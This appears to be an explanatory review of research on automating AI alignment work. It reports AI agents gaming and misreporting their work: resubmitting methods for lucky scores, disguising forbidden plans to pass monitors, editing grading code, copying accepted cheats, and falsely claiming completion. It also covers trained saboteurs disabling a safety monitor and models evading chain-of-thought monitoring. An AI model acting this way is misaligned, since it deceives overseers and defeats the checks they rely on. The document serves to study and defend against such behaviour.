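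In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent's solution used about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. The corresponding training stage for the open model Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

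That comparison makes the agent's result look better than it is. Anthropic's full training must address many problems besides these ten, such as political bias, which the study didn't measure. The 2,400 examples also built on alignment training the unfinished model had already received. And Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours trying to raise the same audit score the team then used to judge it, so part of the 65% may reflect a better fit to the audit rather than better behaviour in general.

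Despite these reservations, the trial is the best evidence so far that an agent can do useful alignment work on a model of commercial quality. In less than three days, the agent came close to the result of a full production process on a broad set of scenarios. The trial is weaker evidence that agents can align successors far more capable than themselves, because Opus 4.8 was only slightly ahead of Sonnet 5.

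### How often the agents cheated

Agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had cheated in ways nobody predicted, so Chen and colleagues searched for cheating systematically. After each run, a monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious records. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%), counting both failed and successful attempts.

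In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark and tried to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, they disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. A few cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The team reported none of the 39 as a winner.

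This is probably partly due to the design. The agents had no access to the test data, and the evaluator only scored code that the monitor had approved. But 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher. The final reviewer was the same model as the agents and may have had the same blind spots. It also depended on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions this way, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

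### Failures without a benchmark

In August, the study's title said that automated researchers "can reliably mitigate alignment failures". The team later dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The new title is more accurate, because agents can improve a score only after someone has recognised a failure and found a way to measure it. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and some that look minor in today's models could become dangerous in more capable ones. Others may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour of training.

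The team suggests that AI could help here too. For example, a model might learn to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier models, or turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered problem into a realistic test. The study did not test either idea. Its results also may not carry over to research that people find hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes in such research to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

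Even for known failures, benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in use. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Pachocki fears that such training could teach even a well-meaning model to make excuses.

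## Can AI find errors that human researchers miss?

AI critics find errors that people miss in text, code and the behaviour of other models. This matters because human checking has become a bottleneck in automated research. But AI critics also report errors that don't exist, and people have to spend time separating these from the real ones. Formal proof largely avoids this problem because ordinary software can check every step, though it can't check whether the theorem is the one people needed.

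### Why finding an error can be easier than avoiding one

Suppose an organiser has to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table. Finding a plan may take hours. To show that a plan is wrong, a critic only has to name two enemies at the same table, and anyone can confirm it in seconds. Many tasks in mathematics and programming are also easier to check than to solve. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) use the same reasoning to explain how a model could notice a mistake in its own work that it had failed to avoid.

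Some errors are harder to find than others. A guest missing from a seating plan is harder to spot than a misplaced one, because the critic has to compare the plan with the full guest list. Showing that the plan has no errors requires checking every table. Many errors in alignment research are probably hard to find in similar ways. If researchers present a benchmark as a measure of honesty, a critic has to think of forms of dishonesty that it leaves out, and experts may disagree about whether the omission matters.

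A criticism helps only if somebody can tell whether it is right. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, and much of it depends on criticisms being easier to check than the work itself.

### Flaws in a summary

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's criticism was that the kingdom is in a video game. Paid reviewers then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either unaided or with up to eight criticisms from the model. With the criticisms, they found about 50% more flaws without taking much longer.

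To test whether reviewers were just accepting whatever the model suggested, the team asked some writers to hide a flaw in their summaries. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 71% of the aided reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unaided reviewers, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. However, the largest increase was in minor flaws, and aided reviewers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

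The models also seemed to detect flaws that they did not write down. They were better at recognizing that a summary was poor than at pointing out what was wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. This limits their use as critics, because a person can check a stated flaw against the text but has to trust a low score that comes without an explanation.

### Bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and record each one, so that anyone judging a review could check whether it had found the bug. For comparison, other contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code by hand, taking about 50 minutes for each piece.

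CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, judges preferred CriticGPT's review to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the human reviewers wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. McAleese and colleagues are sure that some people could have beaten the models. The study compared AI with the reviewers OpenAI used, so it doesn't show that AI outperformed the best experts.

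CriticGPT also invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did. When the team made it list more problems, it found more real bugs but also made up more. Contractors who edited its reviews produced more thorough reviews than unaided people did, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced alone.

The team then tried CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Without criticisms, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, but selecting answers that deserve another look is itself useful. About three in four of its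 criticisms also seem to have had no large effect on the rating.

Claude now does part of the code review at Anthropic. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is good evidence that AI can catch errors that human reviewers miss. But the automated review would have missed the other two thirds, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false warnings its engineers would have had to read.

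Even correct warnings create work. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them.

### One command in 264

A critic of automated research also has to check how an agent got its result. Chen and colleagues couldn't know how much cheating their monitors had missed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and three universities, uses a benchmark called HackBench to measure how much cheating a monitor misses. HackBench contains 169 records of agents working on machine learning research, including a version of the weak-to-strong problem. Every record includes at least one reward hack, such as adding test data to the training set or changing the grading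 code to keep only the best random seed.

The monitor has to identify the exact commands the agent used to cheat. A typical record is over a million characters long and contains 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. In 41 of the records, agents had cheated of their own accord. Agents rarely did so when their instructions forbade it, so the researchers created the other 128 by having a model insert cheating into a record that had none and change the later output to match.

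Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, it found 73% of the hacking commands in a record, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many, 69%, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues had used to confirm suspected cheating, found 55% of the hacking commands. This is another reason to treat their figure of 2.4% as a minimum, although their review didn't necessarily miss nearly half of the cheating, because locating the exact command is harder than deciding whether an agent cheated at all.

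Real monitoring may be harder than HackBench for two reasons. To find the natural examples, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol screen the records before people checked them, so the benchmark leaves out any hack that Sol missed. Every record in the benchmark also contains a hack, so the scores don't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. In practice, most records probably contain no hack, so that rate largely determines how much work the monitor creates.

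### What 95 false alarms cost

Suppose a group of agents has made 1,000 claims, 50 of which are wrong. A critic catches 40 of the wrong claims (80%) but also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones (10%). People then have 135 flagged claims to investigate, only about 30% of which are actually wrong, and the critic has missed the other 10 errors.

If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, people will spend 67.5 hours on them, including 47.5 hours on claims that were correct. Checking every claim at that rate would take 500 hours, so the critic saves most of the work. But half an hour may be far too little for a research result. If checking an alarm requires a full day to repeat an experiment, checking all of them would take 135 working days.

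These rates are realistic. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe agent records and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. If 50 of every 1,000 records were unsafe, the auditor would raise about 41 true alarms and 112 false ones. An untuned version that checked fewer actions to save computing power detected only 37% of unsafe records and wrongly flagged slightly more of the safe ones.

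The time people spend per error found rises sharply as errors become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the same critic finds 4 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. People then spend about 13 hours for each error found, compared with 1.7 hours when 50 claims were wrong. Critics therefore take the most human time per error when looking for rare but serious failures, which is where safety researchers most want to use them. When 96% of alarms are false, people may also stop reading them carefully.

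Reducing false alarms can help more than catching a few more errors. If the critic with 50 errors to find wrongly flagged 2% of sound claims instead of 10%, people would have 59 alarms to investigate instead of 135. McAleese and colleagues found that ranking criticisms can help. They used a model that predicts how highly people would rate each criticism, and the top-ranked ones were more likely to point to real problems and less likely to contain invented ones. A critic can also save time by making its alarms easy to confirm. An engineer can spend a minute or two running a test that makes the code fail, but may need an hour to assess a written argument that it might fail.

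### Hidden goals and saboteurs

To find a flaw in a model, an auditor usually has to get it to misbehave first. Petri, the tool Chen and colleagues used to check their agents' fixes, automates this. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test whether a model would use blackmail to protect its goals. An auditor model invents a situation, plays the users and tools, and can go back and try something else when a conversation is unproductive. A judge model then scores the transcripts and selects the most worrying ones for people to read.

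Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 after trying it on 14 models with 111 instructions. In one set of tests, models working inside fictional companies sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, as wrongdoing. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so researchers can't measure what share of them Petri finds. Instead, they plant a flaw in a model and test whether an auditor finds it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would rate highly, and challenged four human teams to discover this goal. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator, which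 solved it 13% of the time. The investigator tended to stick to its first hypothesis, much as the research agents in other studies kept refining one idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, although Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the agent.

Two other agents did better at easier tasks. One built a test for a behaviour that researchers had described to it, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looked for unspecified problems and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

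*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) is a broader test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 planted behaviours and had learned not to admit it when asked. An agent that could only chat with the models, and was allowed up to ten guesses, identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50%. Constant flattery was easy to detect, but enthusiastic feedback given only to people from Anthropic was nearly impossible to detect unless the agent posed as one of them. A tool that had the model write messages from imaginary users solved this, because some of those users worked at Anthropic.

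The agents often failed even when they had the evidence. They stopped using helpful tools too early, followed false leads, and sometimes saw the planted behaviour without recognising its importance. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in these audits "verifying evidence is harder than surfacing it", unlike with a seating plan, where confirming an error is easier than finding it.

A person can supply some of the missing judgement. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur stopped the crashes by making the monitor detect nothing. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. He classified all five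 models correctly, while Petri's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

Petri's notes on individual transcripts did almost always flag the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of notes into one report, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Better methods of combining evidence might therefore reduce the need for a person. The audit was also fairly easy, since the saboteurs had no training in hiding their sabotage or recognising tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more realistic scenarios to make tests harder to recognise.

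### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a checker can do much better. A proof in the language Lean spells out every step, and a program accepts it only if each step follows from what came before. The check is mechanical, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement or attention. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians value this because they can't personally check every result they rely on, so they tend to trust papers from people they know or journals they respect. With a formal proof, they can build on work by strangers or AI.

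In August 2026, OpenAI released its Astra model's solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with complete Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that none of them contained a "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an internal model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Only about 45% of these papers came with proof code that a computer could check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). OpenAI cautioned that results without such code might contain errors (Alex Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

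According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of these manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on a related construction. A complete Lean proof can't contain such an error, because Lean would reject the faulty step. Without a Lean proof, people have to find such errors themselves. If a specialist needed two days to check each of the roughly 400 manuscripts without proof code, checking them all would take about 800 working days.

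A proof checker can't check whether somebody has proved the right statement. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem about the difference between two quantities may therefore be correct in Lean but mean something other than its author intended. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, though this usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

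In alignment research, the difficult part is often stating the right claim to prove. Someone could validly prove that a model never produces a word on a banned list, but the model might still help with a harmful request using other words. To prove that it never causes harm, people would first have to define harm precisely enough for Lean. Formal proof can remove errors from the mathematical parts of alignment research and from some of its software, but it can't replace judgement about what to prove.

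### Choosing what to test

The other main experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch* examined how much of that judgement people still have to supply. Li and colleagues asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents. Over ten rounds, the agent wrote ten tasks, saw how other models scored on them, and revised them to make them harder. Low scores could also mean that the tasks were broken, so AI judges checked whether each benchmark was correct, feasible, useful and a valid test of the intended ability.

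The judges found errors that could not be seen in the scores. In one benchmark, a file available to the models revealed the answers. In another, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university's home page. One version of a benchmark seemed to be the best so far because models scored only 47.4 out of 100, but the judges rejected it as infeasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually produced a valid one on which Muse Spark scored 43.5.

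The agent needed detailed human direction to produce that benchmark, which is about whether an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. When a person described the aim in a single sentence, Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the resulting benchmark, only slightly below the 90 it scored on one the agent had designed by itself. Its score dropped to 43.5 when a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. Across two benchmarks and three models, detailed direction lowered scores by 28 to 46.5 points compared with no direction.

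Li and colleagues conclude that human input mattered most in forming the problem. The evidence for this is limited because the team had only one fully autonomous run, on a subject the agent chose. But the contrast between a one-sentence aim and a detailed specification doesn't depend on that run. The agent received the human ideas and the carefully chosen sources together, so it is less clear which made the difference. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction made much less difference to Claude Opus 5's score, which was 84.4 with it and 90.7 with the one-sentence aim.

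People could also help later in the process. When the agent stopped making progress on a third benchmark, about bugs that spoil a training run without obvious signs, the team split the agent's work into two branches. In one, a person told the agent to use longer jobs and complete source files, and to test how the repaired code behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the resulting benchmark and 88.1 on the one from the unaided branch. None of this advice concerned what to measure, so people were still contributing to the execution as well as the idea.

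The judges could reject bad versions, but their criticisms alone did not lead the agent to a benchmark as hard as those it made with detailed human direction. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations had the same limitation. Li and colleagues suggest training agents to work better with people, and tried this on programming tasks with simulated users who clarified, changed or corrected their requests. The training raised a small model's success rate on multi-turn competition problems from 23% to 43%. Li and colleagues haven't yet shown that it also helps an agent and a researcher choose a better question.

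## Could automated research look convincing and still be wrong?

AI critics and human reviewers catch many of the errors in automated research, but a decision to release a model also depends on the errors they miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the missed errors could be serious enough to convince a company that a dangerous model is safe. Their argument doesn't assume that alignment is too hard to solve, or that an AI researcher with a hidden goal deliberately undermines the work. They are concerned with research that fails while seeming to succeed, because researchers who looked for a solution and found none would at least know that they had failed, and could hold the model back.

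### A chain of assessments

In a simplified version of the plan that AI companies are pursuing, people first establish that one agent, Agent 0, is not scheming. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on aligning a more capable successor, Agent 1. Their findings go into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work, and Agent 1 helps assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the research at each step. The hope is that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it.

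The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which they gave a 10% chance of rain. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and a company will build only a few generations of models. The assessment also has to cover more than scheming, because an agent that isn't scheming may still judge evidence poorly and could help certify a successor that is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want each assessment to also estimate whether people will be able to evaluate the new agent's research well enough to rely on it in the next round.

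Small risks add up over successive models. If each of ten models had a 1% chance of scheming, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was scheming would be nearly 10%. A company that wrongly estimated each risk at 0.1% would put the total at about 1%.

*Alignment is not solved* takes a more hopeful view of the gradual transition. It argues that the automated alignment researcher will come from many incremental improvements to existing models, so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. This helps with problems that developers notice, but much less with errors they mistake for successes.

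### Mistakes that come to light too late

Steering the research as a whole is also a hard-to-supervise part of an overall safety assessment, along with interpreting proxies and combining overlapping evidence. Researchers have to decide which directions deserve effort and whether the studies cover enough ground. For example, a hundred sound studies of whether a model lies would provide little evidence about whether it seeks power.

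People have often judged such questions badly. Science has progressed anyway, because later work usually exposes earlier mistakes. For example, physicists gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where testing them is harder. In alignment, a mistake might be exposed by the released model causing a catastrophe, so they conclude that agents must make these judgements reliably the first time.

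That is probably too strict for many mistakes. If an assessment misses a common fault, the fault is likely to cause a minor incident first, and the company can then correct its methods. OpenAI got such a warning in 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The argument applies mainly to faults that stay hidden until a model has the ability or the opportunity to do serious damage, and nobody knows how common those are.

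For now, people choose the measures, but agents may later invent their own. If an agent devised a new score like the PGR and it had a subtle flaw, the flaw would affect every method that other agents developed by trying to raise that score.

### Why reviewers may miss more

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. The first is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones judges don't notice.

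Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a body of work, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training then removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, leaving 28. The reviewers now find 8 errors instead of 80, and may conclude that the work is ten times as reliable. The research has improved, but the total number of errors has fallen only by a factor of about 3.6, and the reviewers would miss 20 of the 28 that remain.

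Agents may also make mistakes that human researchers are unlikely to make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test know that it is being tested. Anyone who noticed this could fix it in seconds. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information may leak in ways that reviewers wouldn't know to check.

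The volume of automated research makes it even harder to review. Reviewers with a large backlog have to work quickly, and when a safety assessment draws on thousands of results, they are more likely to miss ways in which those results depend on each other. Some solutions for very capable models may even rest on arguments that people can't follow, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from large amounts of data. A reviewer could study such an argument for months and still miss an error in it.

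Finally, agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which matters most when people combine the evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for these effects without measuring their size, and they accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These rates are high, but a false report of success is easy to spot when the task is known to be impossible. The experts in the shadow evaluations also had little trouble rejecting the agents' papers, but they had spent months on the same questions. Few reviewers of a large body of automated research would know each topic that well.

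### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine the evidence from them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. They give no numbers, but a few invented ones show how much such a mistake could matter.

Suppose that, before anyone studies the new model, it is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper uses a test that every safe model passes, but half of all scheming models pass it too. Each favourable result doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the ten papers are independent, ten doublings raise those odds from 1:1 to 1,024:1. The chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

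Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest the persona selection model as one such assumption. This is the theory that a language model acts like one of the characters it learned from human writing. Say there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, any model would pass all ten tests, whether it is safe or scheming.

In 800 of 1,000 equally likely cases, the assumption is true. The 400 safe models in this group pass all ten tests, and on average fewer than one of the 400 scheming models does. In the other 200 cases the assumption is false, so all 100 safe models and all 100 scheming models pass. About 600 models pass in total, and about 100 of them are scheming. A model that passes therefore has about a 17% chance of scheming, roughly 170 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

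More papers of the same kind would hardly help. Twenty independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about one in a million, but twenty that shared the assumption would leave it at 17%, because the 100 scheming models would pass those tests too. Testing the assumption would help much more. If researchers reduced their doubt about it from 20% to 5%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 5%. Basing five papers on one assumption and five on an unrelated one could achieve about the same, even if each assumption still had a 20% chance of being false.

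The 17% figure depends on what the papers would report if the assumption were false. If the tests would then pass or fail models at random, ten passes in a row would be strong evidence that the assumption was true, and the chance of scheming would be only about 0.1%. A simpler calculation, which keeps the doubt about the assumption at 20% whatever the papers report, gives 10%. A shared assumption is most dangerous when its failure would make every paper favour "safe". For example, ten papers might all assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the model had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, all ten would wrongly favour "safe".

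Researchers can easily see that two papers use the same interpretability technique. Other connections are harder to find, and some involve several papers at once, so comparing papers in pairs wouldn't reveal them. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model acquires an ability that researchers had assumed it would lack, all the papers that relied on that assumption fail together.

Engineers who assess the safety of other systems can partly address this problem by drawing a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which and gives a probability for each connection. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help in alignment too. It would prevent the mistake in the example, but only if someone had thought to include the shared assumption in the diagram.

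### How one cheat spreads

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up each other's faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

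Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated anyway. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats only partly prevented later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, or that they cheat because the record shows them a solution that works. Both explanations may be right.

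Warnings from honest teammates helped most when the check had not yet approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted". Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

In the first of these experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. A reviewer might therefore mistake these different solutions for independent successes, even though they all share one fault. The agents in both of Anthropic's alignment experiments exchanged findings and code on a forum, so faults could have spread among them in a similar way, although Anthropic didn't report that this happened.

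Vaid's results have clear limits. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted.

The habit of cheating also carried over poorly. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted did cheat more on a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of agents with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

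The agents also knew which rule they were breaking. An honest mistake in interpreting an experiment could spread less easily than cheating, because it brings no reward, or more easily, because no rule forbids it. Vaid's study still shows that a team's results aren't independent just because different agents produced them. The same applies to good behaviour. All 84 copies of Opus 5.5 made the right choice, but they count for much less than 84 independent opinions, and they would probably all be wrong on a question the model gets wrong.

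### Reasoning that stays unwritten

In earlier experiments, researchers caught much of the agents' cheating by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Reading it can also expose ordinary errors. For example, a paper may present one analysis as the natural choice when the chain of thought shows that the agent tried six and kept the best.

A year ago, reading a model's chain of thought looked like a fairly dependable safeguard. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that in almost every setting, reading their reasoning worked much better than looking only at their actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* added that models had little control over what they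 wrote in their chains of thought. OpenAI found this reassuring, presumably because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily keep things out of it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected this to change. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, tests of unreleased models indicated that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

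*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技), reports that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it could solve only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to.

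Progress in AI seems to cause part of this decline. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's models and found that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the more it can work out without writing. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over the reasoning it writes. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but from the two together they concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with pretraining. Companies improve pretraining to make their models more capable, so they are unlikely to stop for the sake of readable reasoning.

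If a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, developers may be able to offset the effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) added a stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its answer. The training needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Reasoning became easier to monitor in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had first made less informative, and ordinary models improved too. Another option, which OpenAI noted in 2025, is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can match a larger model that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. It is uncertain whether either approach would be enough for the most capable models.

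An automated research project also takes far more than 40 minutes of thought, so agents will probably keep writing down much of their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. But an error of judgement can take only a moment, and a capable model may dismiss a surprising result as noise without writing anything about it.

The decline also illustrates the problem with shared assumptions. If many studies treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of what it was trying to do, they will all become less reliable when the model stops writing down what matters.

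### Human errors and measurable tasks

Human researchers make systematic errors too, and people already release models based on human research. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and claim only that AI errors may be harder to find. To test this, researchers could give reviewers flawed human research and flawed AI research without telling them which is which, and compare what share of the flaws they catch in each.

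*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper, proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them about the faults. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. The author did not run the experiment and thinks it mostly wouldn't work as designed, though a similar one might. In OpenAI's study of summaries, unaided reviewers missed most of the hidden flaws, but people had written those summaries, so the study can't show whether AI errors are harder to spot.

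A more practical version of this reply is that, as long as people evaluate the important results, they can notice an error that agents keep making and instruct them to avoid it. Many fuzzy choices may also matter little, since a sound conclusion shouldn't depend on the exact wording of a test question. This is reasonable for errors that people can recognise, and it would make automated research better than the most pessimistic account suggests. It doesn't help with errors that people systematically miss, which are the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

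Chen and colleagues accept that automated research can be dangerous when flawed human judgement lets errors through, so they chose tasks in which benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a method works. Researchers have tested this reply to the argument more thoroughly than any of the others, and it holds up within its limits. An agent's opinion of its own work couldn't change its score, and the gains carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen.

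People still had to judge how much those scores mattered, since a higher leaderboard rank didn't always mean better behaviour in the audits. Ten improved scores also don't amount to an overall safety assessment. Limiting agents to measurable tasks leaves that assessment to people, which may be right for now, but it means the hardest part of the work doesn't get any faster.

### Teaching agents better judgement

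To hand the harder judgements to agents, developers have to train them for tasks where human approval is a poor guide. One approach is to train an agent on an easier task and hope that the ability generalises. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such designs, but developers could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to check. An agent that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly.

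The agent may also have learned only how models behave in those particular tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, the agent will become good at predicting test results rather than how honest a model is. Some people expect that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also produce good judgement, and point to fuzzy abilities that models already have, such as writing well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell whether a story is good, so models could have learned to write well from direct feedback rather than from training on checkable tasks.

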